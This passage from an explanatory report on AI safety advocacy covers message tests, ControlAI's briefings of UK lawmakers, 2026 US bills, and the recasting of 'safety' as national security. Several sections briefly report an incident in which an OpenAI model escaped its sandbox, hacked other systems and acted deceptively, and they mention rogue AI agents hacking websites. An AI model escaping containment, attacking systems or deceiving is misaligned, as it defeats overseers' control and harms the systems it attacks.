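These explanations come from research on other subjects, and Trippenbach and colleagues acknowledge that they have no direct experimental evidence that they apply to AI. The first fits the facts least well, because reminders of death did not put people off when they could picture the deaths. Weapons of mass destruction also remind people of death, yet messages about them did better than messages about extinction, and so did the news about chatbots and suicide. Web searches for "AI extinction" peaked in May 2023, when the Center for AI Safety published its statement, but stayed rare. After the news in August 2025 about the suicide of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old from California, far more people searched for AI and suicide,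 and searches for "AI regulation" rose as well.

*The Day After*, a 1983 film about nuclear war, is a difficult case for the view that the threat of extinction can't mobilize the public. Trippenbach and colleagues reply that nuclear war was not remote in 1983, because people had seen pictures of Hiroshima and many remembered bombed cities. If they are right, lack of experience with a threat is a bigger obstacle to mobilizing people than fear of death.

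A simpler explanation is that people find extinction unlikely. In Hoes and Gilardi's third experiment, respondents thought catastrophic outcomes would have about as much impact as present harms if they happened, but rated them much less likely and considered AI less capable of causing them. Someone who doubts that a disaster will happen has little reason to sign a petition against it, however bad it would be. An advocate facing this kind of doubt should spend less time describing the disaster and more showing how it could happen.

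Vivid detail seems to increase concern about harm from AI. *If trying to communicate about AI risks make it vivid*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, reports an experiment in which 1,794 people in the United States, Britain and Australia read one of several stories about such harm. All the stories raised concern, but those about identifiable victims raised it more than those with statistics, apparently because readers found them more vivid. In the Seismic test, by contrast, plain warnings about jobs and children did better than emotional storytelling. A full story may work differently from a one-line message.

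Making a distant danger feel close does not always change what people want the government to do. Ashkinaze, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *The As-If Machine*, built software that uses AI to help people write a story about their own lives under some future event. They tested it on cuts to science funding with 1,007 people and on a cyberattack against satellites with 894. Compared with reading an expert's story, writing their own made the problems feel closer to people by 0.36 and 0.38 standard deviations (a measure of how much people's answers vary). Support for action rose by 0.54 standard deviations on satellites but only 0.16 on science funding, where the increase came almost entirely from people who knew little about the subject. Neither experiment was about the dangers of AI, but a satellite attack, like those dangers, is unfamiliar to most people and not yet tied to a party. This gives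 some reason to expect that personal, concrete stories about an AI disaster could change opinions, particularly before voters have heard much about it.

### Does extinction distract from present harms?

Some critics also object that talk of extinction draws attention away from people AI is already hurting, and that this suits technology companies. *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025) lays out one version of the argument, in which talk of extinction makes AI seem more powerful, which increases hype and investment, which distracts from present harms. Each step is open to question. ChatGPT may have caused both the investment and the fear, and more investment need not mean less attention to harm. The suspicion about companies is more plausible, since executives who warn of future dangers while resisting regulation could distract from present ones.

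Hoes and Gilardi tested whether people are distracted in this way, and mostly found that they aren't. In the first experiment, reading about catastrophe raised people's estimate of AI's capability to cause present harms by 0.18 points on a five-point scale. In the third, the increase was smaller and not significant after correction. The result closest to distraction came from the second experiment, where the catastrophe headlines lowered the perceived impact of present harms by 0.42 points on a ten-point scale. That result narrowly missed significance after correction, and the third experiment, which had more participants, did not reproduce it. Throughout, participants worried more about present harms than about catastrophe.

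Hoes described the finding cautiously in a University of Zurich press release, saying that discussion of long-term risks does not "automatically" come at the expense of present problems. Reading five headlines is also very different from hearing about extinction for years. A person can worry about bias and extinction at the same time, but a committee that uses its only AI hearing of the spring for superintelligence can't use it for hiring software. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) similarly says that the experiments count against distraction in individuals but leave open what happens to funding, expertise and regulators' attention. Advocates can tell a worried legislator that talking about catastrophe won't make voters care less about present harms, but they can't yet say it won't take legislative time away from those harms.

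### After the incidents of summer 2026

Both rankings predate the AI incidents of summer 2026, which gave people an example of a model slipping out of control. *Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests* (2026), by Engagious, a firm that tests political messages, compares reactions before and after one of those incidents. The firm held focus groups with conservative men, conservative women, liberal men and liberal women on July 28 and 29 and again on August 13 and 20. In a dial test, participants turn a dial while they listen to show how they feel about each part of a message.

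In July, the script cited warnings from Elon Musk, Sam Altman and Dario Amodei, who run leading AI companies, to make catastrophe believable. This worked fairly well on liberals but not on conservatives. Then more details emerged about an incident involving Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. An OpenAI model had escaped its "sandbox", the closed environment meant to contain it, hacked others and acted deceptively. In August, Engagious replaced the executives' warnings with a simple account of this incident. Most participants had not heard of it, and many were horrified. According to Engagious, they no longer saw catastrophic risks as implausible scaremongering.

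This is weak evidence for the size of the effect. Engagious gives no scores, focus groups are small, and people weren't randomly assigned to the two scripts. The firm also made other changes between the rounds. It replaced the claim that AI makes people dumber, which AI users did not think applied to them, with the claim that AI is dehumanizing. It also acknowledged that the risks sound like Hollywood, after which participants brought up *The Terminator* and *2001: A Space Odyssey* themselves. Still, the result fits the idea that doubt is the main obstacle, since conservatives who didn't trust a technology executive's prediction could accept something that had already happened.

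Engagious recommends starting with present concerns such as jobs, data centers and children, then describing the Hugging Face incident, and only then turning to catastrophe and the laws that might prevent it. It didn't test this order against any other, so an advocate with fifteen minutes can't be sure the opening on jobs is necessary. Conservatives responded better to specific measures, such as a "kill switch" or a duty to report incidents, than to "more regulation". Some liberals doubted that the government would enforce the rules competently.

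Participants in July supported all six policies that Engagious described, whether or not they worried about catastrophe. The policies included government testing of AI systems, tighter controls on chip exports and letting states pass safety laws if Congress does nothing. Advocates may therefore be able to win support for a safety bill from people who aren't convinced that AI could cause a catastrophe.

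## Warning lawmakers directly about catastrophe

Some advocates would warn a legislator about extinction even if the warning did badly in every message test, because extinction is what worries them. They also think that advocates who hide their main worry will end up with a law that doesn't address it. Many of their critics within the safety movement share the worry, but expect advocates who speak bluntly to lose credibility and bills they might have passed.

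### The case for candor

In *A case for courage, when speaking of AI danger* (2025), Nate Soares, co-author with Eliezer Yudkowsky of the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, urges advocates to say plainly what they think the real problem is. They can be polite and can tell a senator that he or she doesn't have to agree. But Soares argues that someone who mainly fears superintelligence shouldn't talk instead about terrorists making bioweapons just because that sounds more respectable, and that someone who thinks disaster is likely shouldn't call it a small chance that deserves attention because the stakes are high.

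Soares describes a dinner with an elected official at which the other guests, though encouraged to speak their minds, softened their message and suggested only that future AIs might help Iran make nuclear material. The official was already worried about superintelligence wiping out humanity, and thought the process could start in as little as three years.

Soares also thinks that soft messages produce weak bills, which then make the danger harder to believe in. The example is SB 1047, which Soares describes as more or less a requirement for annual safety reports. On this view, asking only for annual reports makes it hard to believe that advocates really think everyone is going to die. Soares had advised the bill's drafters to talk explicitly about extinction and to write rules strong enough to prevent it. After Newsom's veto, one drafter concluded that the bill had been slightly too controversial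 and that a weaker one might have become law. Soares concluded that the message had failed. Senator Ted Cruz of Texas was saying that regulation would put America behind China, and Vance that it would entrench the existing technology companies, so neither was treating AI as a threat to human survival.

Soares admits that the veto fits both explanations. The drafter's view looks a little better because Newsom signed the narrower SB 53 a year later. Soares could reply that a transparency law doesn't prevent extinction.

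The essay's other evidence is the response to the book. Soares and Yudkowsky sought endorsements from about seven national security professionals, of whom five praised the book strongly and one gave a qualified statement. But most elected officials declined to comment, and the members of Congress who praised the book in private would not do so in public. These legislators were therefore open to the argument but did not yet think it safe to agree publicly.

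### What bluntness can cost

*A case for courage, when speaking of AI danger* drew several objections from readers. One was that people constantly hear that they must attend to some unlikely disaster because it would be terrible, and have learned to ignore such claims. Soares answered that this is a reason to be more candid, since most people who have studied the danger don't think the chance is tiny. Another reader warned against treating the danger as obvious when the listener has never thought about it, because the listener may feel stupid or wonder whether the speaker is an ideologue, and not voice their real objection. This reader would still state the concern plainly, but acknowledge which parts are hard to accept.

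The sharpest disagreement was over votes. One critic thought a stricter SB 1047 would have been easier to attack, and couldn't see who would have switched to supporting it. The AI companies and investors who lobbied for the veto certainly wouldn't have. Soares replied that the advice had been to write a different bill focused on extinction, and recalled expecting that such a bill would be less likely to pass but would improve the public conversation. So the two sides partly want different things. A lobbyist who needs a law this year has good reason to soften the message, while someone trying to change which laws legislators will consider in five years has less reason to.

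People who speak candidly about the risk don't always support the same remedy. One critic, who puts the chance of catastrophe nearer 25 percent than 90 percent, objected that a movement to stop AI could make many possible futures worse, depending on how it stopped AI. Someone with this view can honestly tell a senator that the situation is reckless, but can't honestly ask for a ban without explaining in detail how it should be designed.

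### ControlAI's briefings

ControlAI has warned more than a hundred British legislators directly about catastrophe from AI. García Martínez's *What We Learned from Briefing 140+ Lawmakers on the Threat from AI* reports 140 first briefings between September 2024 and February 2026, 126 with parliamentarians and 14 with staff alone. About 42 percent involved members of the House of Commons, 35 percent members of the House of Lords, and 22 percent members of the Scottish, Welsh and Northern Irish legislatures. ControlAI asked them to sign a statement whose first sentence mentions extinction. Staffers and MPs who saw the wording early on predicted that nobody would sign it.

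By May 2025, one in three lawmakers who had met with García Martínez had signed. By May 5, 2026, ControlAI had 125 signatories, 93 of them in the UK Parliament, according to lgonza's *How effective is ControlAI's parliamentary outreach*. About 48.5 percent of the politicians who were not already supporters signed after a meeting. ControlAI had roughly three people working on Parliament and started with no contacts there.

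These numbers disprove the prediction that nobody would sign. They don't show that the word "extinction" won more signatures than a milder word would have, because ControlAI didn't offer a milder statement to a similar group. Lawmakers who agree to a meeting about the dangers of AI are probably also more receptive than those who ignore the invitation.

lgonza and a co-author compare the campaign with eight others in Britain and put its speed of recruitment at or near the top. They belong to Torchbearer Community, a group that some ControlAI staff founded, and they acknowledge the conflict of interest. By another measure ControlAI did less well. Only about half of its Westminster signatories, or some 46, were MPs, gathered over sixteen months. The People's Pledge, a 2011 campaign for a referendum on membership of the European Union, signed up 87 MPs in about twelve. It had a sympathetic press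 and a popular cause, however, while few people in Parliament had heard of superintelligence when ControlAI began.

ControlAI's method also partly addresses the objection about credibility. García Martínez gives the lawmaker a copy of the Center for AI Safety's 2023 extinction statement to read the list of Nobel laureates, scientists and AI executives who signed it. A policy adviser lacks the authority to make the case alone, so García Martínez doesn't open the meeting by asserting that AI could kill everyone. When some lawmakers suspect the executives of hyping their products, García Martínez points to Geoffrey Hinton, who left Google to speak about the risks, and to employees who were willing to give up millions of dollars in equity to do the same.

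### What a signature commits a lawmaker to

ControlAI's statement is easier to sign than its opening reference to extinction suggests. The first sentence only reports that Nobel laureates, scientists and executives have called for reducing the risk of extinction, which is true whatever the signatory believes. The statement then says specialized AI benefits growth and medicine, warns that superintelligence would "compromise national and global security", and calls on the government to keep its promise of binding regulation on the most powerful systems. Signatories don't endorse a particular bill, deadline or ban. Labour MPs who sign are asking their own party's government to do what it has already promised.

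ControlAI has since asked lawmakers to do more than sign, and their response gives a better idea of how much support the signatures represent. In March 2026, eleven MPs from three parties co-sponsored an amendment, drafted with ControlAI's help, that would let ministers order the shutdown of data centers or AI systems in an emergency. On September 8, the Labour MP Alex Sobel introduced a bill to ban the development and use of artificial superintelligence. ControlAI drafted the bill, according to Pinsent Masons' *Lawmakers seek ban on ‘superintelligent’ AI*. Three days later, more than 70 MPs and peers, including 15 former ministers, asked Prime Minister Andy Burnham to support it and seek an international agreement, according to Stan (2026), *70 UK lawmakers want a superintelligence ban, No 10 says no*.

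Seventy names on a call for a ban is a lot, given that 93 people at Westminster had signed the much vaguer statement by May. For at least some of those early signers, the statement must have been a first step toward a stronger commitment. But the government rejected the bill, which was due for its second reading on November 13. Private members' bills like Sobel's rarely become law because Parliament sets aside little time for them.

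Most of ControlAI's supporters are backbenchers, who can't make the government act. Companies have far better access to ministers, who can. lgonza and the co-author found records of at least 530 meetings about AI between ministers and the AI industry or its allies from late 2024 through 2025, and about one with ControlAI.

ControlAI's work in Congress is at an earlier stage. By May 2026, the equivalent of 1.2 full-time staff had briefed 18 members and aides from more than 90 offices over about nine months.

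### The Hawley-Blumenthal bill

The AI Risk Evaluation Act, which Hawley and Blumenthal introduced in September 2025, is the closest thing in Congress to a bipartisan bill based on worst-case AI risks. The Department of Energy would test models for signs that people could lose control of them and for ways to misuse them. A company that released a model without taking part in the testing would face a fine of at least $1 million a day.

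This is a much tougher remedy than annual reports, and one of its sponsors is among the Senate's best-known conservatives. Soares could fairly cite it as a sign that a grave warning can lead to a strong bill. But a year later the bill still hadn't come to a vote. When the two senators pressed the leadership for one in September 2026, they argued from recent events, which a senator can follow without ever having thought about superintelligence. According to *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill* (Solender, 2026), they wrote that swarms of rogue AI agents had hacked public websites and "removed lingering doubts" about the damage such agents could do to computer systems.

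### September 2026

Jacob Coxon, a researcher at Anthropic, resigned in early September, while Congress was still in recess. He wrote that the people building AI believe it "could kill us all by the end of the decade". Within days, other current and former employees of Anthropic and OpenAI voiced similar fears. The summer's AI incidents made these warnings harder to dismiss as science fiction.

Senators Cruz, Amy Klobuchar of Minnesota and John Thune, the Republican majority leader, were already writing an AI safety bill. *Bipartisan AI safety bill gains momentum on the Hill* (Gold, 2026) reported on September 10 that they might introduce it the following week. Gold's sources thought no other bill had a chance before 2027. Cruz chairs the Senate Commerce Committee, which would handle the bill, so he and Thune were two of the people best placed to bring it to a vote.

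Cruz described the subject as "catastrophic risks involving biological or nuclear threats". Soares warns against this kind of substitute, yet it gave a senator who had long opposed AI regulation a reason to negotiate. It also left out loss of control, the danger that the summer's incidents had made vivid. Senators did discuss broader remedies, including letting the commerce secretary demand proof that developers were taking reasonable steps to prevent harm, according to Ya Libnan's *US senators weigh requiring AI giants to commit to preventing catastrophe* (2026), a reprinted Reuters story.

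The talks soon ran into trouble. Maria Cantwell of Washington, the committee's senior Democrat, aired her concerns in public, and *Disagreements reemerge in bipartisan AI safety talks* (Gold, 2026) described a dispute over how far the bill should go. On September 13, House Speaker Mike Johnson said that Congress should not "smother American innovation". The next day, Trump wrote that the idea of AI taking over the world and destroying humanity was a "HOAX".

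Critics of blunt talk predict dismissals like Trump's post, but it is less clear that such talk caused Trump's and Johnson's opposition. Both already opposed regulating AI before Coxon resigned, and Johnson's objection would apply equally to a bill about bioweapons.

On September 16, twenty organizations and five individuals sent senators a joint letter, published by Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI, 2026), warning that the most advanced systems present "substantial catastrophic and plausibly existential risks to humanity". The signatories included safety groups such as Encode and the Future of Life Institute, but also groups that don't normally lobby about existential risk: Consumer Reports, the children's media advocate Common Sense Media, the Institute for Family Studies (a conservative-leaning research group), and the consumer advocate Public Citizen.

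Most of the letter would have suited consumer groups without the phrase "plausibly existential." The signatories argued that companies had repeatedly broken the public's trust and couldn't be left to write their own rules. They asked for binding government standards, mandatory independent testing, and a federal minimum that states could exceed. They mentioned protections for whistleblowers and for children using chatbots only as further measures that deserved attention. So a consumer group could sign for its usual reasons and accept the phrase as a description of how serious the matter was. The letter shows that the phrase no longer kept such groups from signing, but not that it persuaded them to sign. The demand to let states go further also conflicted with the senators' draft, which would have overridden state laws.

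No bill passed. In mid-September, the Senate blocked Kennedy's attempt to pass the kill-switch bill by unanimous consent (Anadolu Agency, *US Senate blocks AI ‘kill switch’ bill amid debate over superintelligence risks*, 2026). By September 29, the main talks had stalled. Cruz told Everett and Gold, in *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate* (2026), that without an agreement between the parties, the committee could take up the bill only after the election.

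That same day, Mark Warner, a Virginia Democrat and vice chair of the Senate Intelligence Committee, asked for unanimous consent to pass the Artificial Intelligence Risk Management and Security Act. Cruz objected, according to Warner's office. Warner promised to keep trying (Belmore, 2026, *Warner vows to keep pushing AI safety bill after Republican objection*).

### The superintelligence ban

In September, Sanders and Representative Greg Casar of Texas introduced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, the most direct response to a belief that AI could cause human extinction. The bill would outlaw superintelligent AI and systems with certain "precursor" traits, pause the development of advanced AI, and create a federal Department of Artificial Intelligence. "Candidates have got to start talking about it now," Sanders said (Wu, 2026, *Progressive Democrats push superintelligence ban*).

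With Republicans in control of Congress and Trump in the White House, this was a messaging bill, one that states a position but has little chance of passing. It did not unite progressives. Ro Khanna, a California Democrat, had just proposed a different plan that would require companies to get certification for new models and could subject them to criminal penalties. In November, the libertarian magazine Reason attacked the bill's breadth in *Bernie Sanders' 'Superintelligence' Ban Would Criminalize Today's AI*. By then, Casar was calling a narrower ban on recursive self-improvement, in which AI builds better AI, a priority for the next Congress.

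Casar's narrower proposal still addresses the danger that worries Soares. Advocates can describe the worst case frankly and still compromise on the remedy, as long as it addresses that case. A ban also depends heavily on how superintelligence is defined, because lawmakers may agree that nobody should build a machine that could destroy humanity but disagree about which existing models are steps toward one.

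### Did argument or events open the door?

The timing suggests that Congress responded mainly to events. Hawley and Blumenthal had made nearly the same case for a year without getting a vote. Then, in a single week, Solender found several new bipartisan efforts and renewed interest in old ones, including a House kill-switch bill from Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican. Solender notes that it usually takes a crisis for the two parties to cooperate. In 2025, one of Soares's critics had similarly attributed Washington's growing openness almost entirely to better AI rather than better arguments.

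The summer's incidents are a weaker explanation for support in Britain, where ControlAI already had 125 signatories before they occurred. García Martínez still gives part of the credit to outside causes, such as sexualized deepfakes and the visible speed of AI progress. Support also spread by imitation. The first ten signatures were the hardest to get, and after forty or fifty, supporters began introducing their colleagues.

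Argument and events are also hard to separate in Coxon's case. The resignation made news without revealing a new accident or experiment. It mattered because someone who built AI for a living repeated an old argument and gave up a job over it. When senators suddenly wanted to act, the available bills were those that colleagues and advocates had already written. Events seem to have determined when Congress paid attention, and earlier arguments influenced the proposals available to it. Neither settled the dispute over how much to require of companies, and the attention lasted about three weeks before the Senate left for the campaign.

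### Since the election

By early December 2026, Congress had passed none of these bills. Newsweek's *AI Regulations Take Center Stage in Congress With New Bipartisan Caucus* (2026) reports that proposals on subjects from copyright to kill switches are still pending, and that members are already turning to the Congress that begins in January. Sanders has declared AI a national emergency and again called for a pause and a ban on superintelligence. Lieu had privately urged Democratic leaders to set up a bipartisan select committee on AI if they won the House, and they have since won it. Such a committee would give advocates a regular place to warn both parties about extinction risk, without waiting for another resignation.

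## Recasting safety as security and American leadership

Vice President Vance told an AI summit in Paris on February 11, 2025 that "the AI future is not going to be won by hand-wringing about safety" (Vance 2025, *Remarks*). Within four months, Britain and the United States had both removed "safety" from the names of their AI testing institutes. Advocates wanted much the same policies as before, but they now had to persuade an administration that disliked the word "safety", so many began to talk about national security and American leadership instead.

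### Why the word became a liability

When Trump returned to office, the word "safety" was already associated with Democratic AI policy. President Biden's 2023 order on "safe, secure, and trustworthy" AI told companies to test their models and share the results with the government before release. Trump revoked it on the first day of his second term, according to Platformer's *The Trump administration's AI doomer moment*, and three days later signed an order titled "Removing Barriers to American Leadership in Artificial Intelligence".

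To the new administration, "safety" also suggested large companies shutting out competitors and officials censoring speech. In the Paris speech, Vance said that when a "massive incumbent" asks for safety regulations, leaders should ask whether the rules would help the public or the company. He accepted that the internet should be safe from child predators, but not that a government should keep adults from opinions it considers misinformation.

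Neither complaint concerned biological weapons or loss of control. In the same speech, Vance promised to protect American AI and chips "from theft and misuse" and to keep dangerous capabilities from adversaries. An advocate could therefore argue for testing models in words that Vance had already used. *Vance Outlines an Open, Forward-Looking AI Agenda* (Hodges, 2025), a favorable account for a conservative outlet, also quoted his assurance that not all safety concerns would "go out the window".

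The worry about censorship has lasted. In the free speech section of its *National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence Legislative Recommendations* (2026), the White House asked Congress to stop the government from coercing AI providers.

### What governments renamed

| | Earlier name | Later name |
|---|---|---|
| International summit | AI Safety Summit (2023) | AI Action Summit (February 2025) |
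| British institute | AI Safety Institute | AI Security Institute (February 14, 2025) |
| American institute | AI Safety Institute | Center for AI Standards and Innovation (June 3, 2025) |
| American research consortium | AI Safety Institute Consortium | NIST AI Consortium (May 29, 2026) |

The United States and Britain declined to sign the declaration of the AI Action Summit in Paris, but the countries that signed, including China, had also shifted their focus away from safety. The declaration, *Statement on Inclusive and Sustainable Artificial Intelligence for People and the Planet* (2025), is mostly about access to AI, jobs, energy and development. One short paragraph on "Trust and Safety" praises the earlier summits.

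Three days after Vance's speech, British technology secretary Peter Kyle announced the British institute's new name at a security conference in Munich. The UK government's press release, *Tackling AI security risks to unleash growth and deliver Plan for Change*, lists chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks, fraud and child sexual abuse among the institute's concerns, and rules out work on bias or freedom of speech. Kyle nevertheless said the institute's work "won't change". In a letter to the chair of the Commons science committee ten days later, Kyle (2025) added that risks might come not only from people who misuse AI but "from the models themselves". So loss of control stayed within the institute's remit, although the press release had not mentioned it.

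Some British groups were unhappy. Michael Birtwhistle of the Ada Lovelace Institute, which studies the social effects of AI, told UKAuthority that the government seemed to be turning from safety to national security. The AI Now Institute, a critic of the technology industry, saw the government institute's partnership with a defense laboratory as a move toward military uses of AI.

The American institute's survival was less certain. In February 2025, Fortune (2025) discussed the possibility that the administration would gut it. Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, kept it under a new name, usually shortened to CAISI. The US Department of Commerce's *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick* (2025) lists the center's tasks, which include testing for "demonstrable risks, such as cybersecurity, biosecurity, and chemical weapons", looking for back doors in adversaries' systems,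 resisting foreign regulation of American technology and working for "US dominance" of international standards.

US Commerce Secretary Lutnick was also suspicious of security language. His department quotes him complaining that "censorship and regulations have been used under the guise of national security".

Americans for Responsible Innovation welcomed the change. Its president, Brad Carson, called it a continuation of the institute's "core mission under a new name" (MacKenzie, *Commerce Transforms Center for AI Standards and Innovation*). Carvao (2025), a critic of the change, saw a shift from reducing long-term risk to putting innovation and speed above everything else. Both have a point, because CAISI kept testing models but also took on the job of promoting the industry it tests. In May 2026 it signed agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI to test their models for national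 security risks.

NIST, the federal standards agency that runs the consortium, renamed it and put new emphasis on innovation and adoption, but also restarted its group on chemical and biological security. Another group, which studies bias and misinformation, works with IARPA, an intelligence research agency, so that analysts can use language models with confidence. Even bias could therefore stay on the agenda once it had a security purpose. FedScoop's *NIST AI consortium reemerges with new name, scope and call for members* notes that NIST had published almost nothing about the consortium's earlier work, so it is hard to tell how much that work has changed.

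### How advocates changed their wording

In 2023, the Center for AI Safety released a 22-word statement calling for "mitigating the risk of extinction" to be a global priority (Fortune, 2023). Two years later, a newer group, the Alliance for Secure AI, wrote to Trump, Vance and the leaders of Congress. *Demand Transparency and Accountability in AI Now* raises questions about protecting critical infrastructure, transparency at high-risk laboratories and the future of work.

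These are different organizations, so the contrast shows a change in the movement's vocabulary more than a change of mind. The Future of Life Institute allows a comparison within one group. It called for a pause in March 2023 and for a prohibition on superintelligence in October 2025. According to CBS News, it sought signatures for the 2025 call that would appeal to Trump's supporters, including those of Bannon and the broadcaster Glenn Beck. When Trump signed an order on AI testing in June 2026, the institute's president praised him for treating frontier AI as a threat to "our national security, our economy, and the stability of our world". But the institute still wanted mandatory reviews and government power to block releases.

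Carson's letter to Trump of May 11, 2026 shows how an experienced lobbying group, Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026), does this. The letter opens by praising the administration's reported plan to screen new models. It then cites the "broad national security risks" revealed by Claude Mythos, an Anthropic model with powerful hacking abilities, and ends by offering to help with "enabling American leadership in AI innovation".

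Carson also addressed Vance's suspicion of incumbents. The reviews would cover only developers that had spent at least $100 million on computing for frontier training in the past year or earned at least $500 million a year from AI. Exempting small companies makes it harder to argue that the largest ones want the rules to keep out rivals.

On July 30, after an OpenAI model had escaped its test environment and hacked others, Carson, Brendan Steinhauser and other advocates asked the administration for an investigation. They wrote that the country could still adopt protections that "preserve America's AI leadership" (Americans for Responsible Innovation, 2026). In September, Americans for Responsible Innovation published the joint letter to senators, which included the phrase "plausibly existential risks". Advocates still used such language, but less with Trump.

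The shift is less clear in bill titles. The title of California's 2024 bill SB 1047, the "Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act", combined safety with security and innovation before Trump returned to office. Senator Marsha Blackburn went further with the title of her proposal for a single federal rulebook, the Trump America AI Act. She told Mitchell that Trump had asked for the bill.

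### What happens to each proposal

**Testing for dangerous capabilities** is recast as weapons and cyber defense. This proposal changes least, because the same test shows whether a model can help someone make a pathogen or break into a power grid, whether it is called safety or security. The security framing also makes some legal tools available. Carson suggested withholding federal contracts from developers that had not passed an evaluation, and requiring reports under the Defense Production Act, which gives the president powers over industry for national defense.

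The danger is that officials accept only part of the list. Carson endorsed the government's focus on hacking, asked it to add chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear and explosive weapons, and then named deceptive models, self-replication and automated AI research as "additional areas of interest". Trump's June 2, 2026, order, "Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security", set up testing for hacking abilities. Developers may give the government access to a model for up to 30 days before releasing it to trusted partners, according to Taft's *President Trump Signs Executive Order Seeking Government Review of AI Models*. The order expressly creates no mandatory licensing. The White House completed the details in August, according to Stanciuc's *US finalises voluntary tests for AI models’ hacking powers* (2026).

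Advocates can present **loss of control** as a problem of unreliable military systems. They can tell a hawk that no commander wants a weapon that ignores orders, or that behaves well in tests but differently in battle. This is true, but it applies only to systems the military buys, and gives the government little reason to inspect a model that a company uses internally, which is one of the cases that worries safety researchers.

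The summer's incidents gave advocates a better way to present safety as a security issue, since a model that breaks out and hacks other companies has carried out a cyberattack even if nobody ordered it. The July letter accordingly asked for rules on companies' internal capabilities as well as their products. Still, testing what a terrorist could do with a model won't necessarily reveal what the model might do unprompted, so an agency can be very good at the first kind of testing and neglect the second.

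Safety advocates present **lab security** as protection from Chinese theft. They want companies to guard their models closely because a thief could remove the safeguards. Hawks want the same protections to keep America ahead, and they also want controls on what companies may sell. Hawley, for example, introduced a bill to ban imports and exports of AI technology between the United States and China. But focusing on China can leave out other intruders. Carson argued that companies should report incidents even when they involve unreleased models, citing a report that unauthorized users had gained access to Mythos.

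Recasting safety as security reduces transparency, because governments often keep security work secret. The June order made the hacking benchmarks classified, and in September CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026) reported that the administration had still not released its testing framework. On September 9, a coalition sent Trump a letter, posted by Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026), asking him to publish it. These advocates had obtained a form of government testing, but they couldn't check what it involved.

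Advocates who use this framing mostly avoid proposing pauses or treaties. If AI is a contest with China, an American pause helps China catch up or pull ahead, and a treaty depends on trusting China. Carson's letter proposes neither. A treaty may be more realistic than this framing suggests, since Trump said after meeting President Xi Jinping in May 2026 that they had "talked about possibly working together for guardrails".

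### The conservative letter of May 2026

Trump's own supporters made the boldest use of security language. On May 15, 2026, Humans First sent Trump a letter with more than 60 signatories, asking for an executive order that would require testing and government approval of "potentially dangerous" frontier models before release. This demand went further than voluntary testing because the government could have blocked a model's release.

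The signatories compared AI to nuclear materials and aircraft, which already face strict controls. The Washington Examiner's *Conservative group urges Trump to test most powerful AI models* (2026) reports their warning that AI could help people design bioweapons, break into critical infrastructure or manipulate financial markets. These warnings suit the audience, since messages about weapons did relatively well among Trump voters in the Seismic test. Gizmodo's *Steve Bannon Petitions Trump to Review New AI Models Before Their Release* quotes their view that no company should have "unilateral authority" to deploy technology that could affect national security.

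They added a populist complaint that a security agency would not make. They wrote that America did not become great by letting "unelected elites" experiment on the public.

The Decoder's *MAGA-aligned groups want government oversight of frontier AI models* names several signatories:

- Amy Kremer, chair of Humans First
- Steve Bannon
- Brendan Steinhauser of the Alliance for Secure AI
- Jason Van Beek of the Future of Life Institute
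- Michael Toscano of the Institute for Family Studies
- Ryan Girdusky of the 1776 Project PAC, a conservative campaign group
- Geoffrey Miller, a psychologist at the University of New Mexico

About three dozen church leaders also signed, according to WCBM's *Trump allies push for government testing, approval of ‘potentially dangerous’ AI systems*. Bannon had endorsed the prohibition on superintelligence seven months earlier, but in this letter the signers asked only for testing and approval.

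It is hard to credit the letter with the June order. The administration was already considering reviews, largely because of Mythos, before the letter arrived, and the order rejected the mandatory approval the signatories wanted. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reported that even officials who favored testing had backed away from approval. Daniel Schiff, co-author of the email experiment on state legislators, told WCBM that whether the letter by itself would "move things" was "another question", but he thought a coalition with money and links to churches could have influence over time.

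The organizers faced an attack on their motives despite the letter's conservative wording. On the day the letter became public, the Washington Examiner's *From effective altruists to MAGA* (2026) asked whether Kremer was the "witting or unwitting conservative face" of a movement begun by effective altruists. Effective altruists try to do the most good with their money and careers, and their community includes many AI safety advocates. The letter's signatories included someone from the Future of Life Institute, so opponents could easily point to a link with the wider safety movement.

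### The same words can support a race

The main objection to this strategy is that it strengthens the case for developing AI faster. A senator who believes that AI will decide the next war may conclude that America must build it before China does, and that fifty sets of state rules are a handicap. Opponents of regulation already argue this way. In March, Independent Women (2026) published a letter that praised Trump's "direction for American leadership in AI" and urged Congress to adopt the White House framework rather than allow a "patchwork" of restrictive policies. The America First Policy Institute (2025) has a $10 million project called "Winning the AI Race". Its AI policy director, Yusuf Mahmood, told Mitchell that the country needs transparency from technology companies but must not regulate so heavily that it loses to China.

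In early 2026, the Pentagon used security powers against Anthropic, designating it a supply-chain risk after the company refused to let the military use its models for "any lawful purpose", as Gizmodo recounts. A federal appeals court upheld the designation in September, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic asks the full appeals court to rehear its Pentagon case* (2026).

Advocates reply that a secure lead makes it easier to regulate AI. In *The Coming AI Backlash*, written for the Council on Foreign Relations, McGuire argues that the United States should keep its chips, chipmaking equipment, cloud computing and models out of China's hands. With a larger lead, it could test models for safety at home without fear of falling behind. McGuire adds that delaying regulation also puts competitiveness at risk, because after a crisis Congress might rush through rules that harm American companies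 and still fail to protect the public.

This argument is a good answer to a hawk who supports export controls, but it is weaker while the government lets companies such as Nvidia sell advanced chips to China. It also doesn't specify how large a lead is enough, so a company can always say the country has no time to spare.

The reply works less well for state laws. Most legislators regard national security as a federal responsibility, so describing AI as a weapons problem gives them little reason to let California regulate it. In September 2026, advocates asked for a federal minimum that states could exceed, but the senators' draft, which Cruz also presented in security terms, would have overridden state laws.

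## Child safety: the argument both parties accept

Protecting children, unlike national security, has always been partly the states' job, and few legislators of either party want to change that. In April 2026, the Senate Judiciary Committee voted 22 to 0 to ban AI companions (chatbots that simulate a friend or partner) for anyone under 18. Safety advocates want to know whether this agreement could also support rules for frontier AI.

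### Why both parties listen

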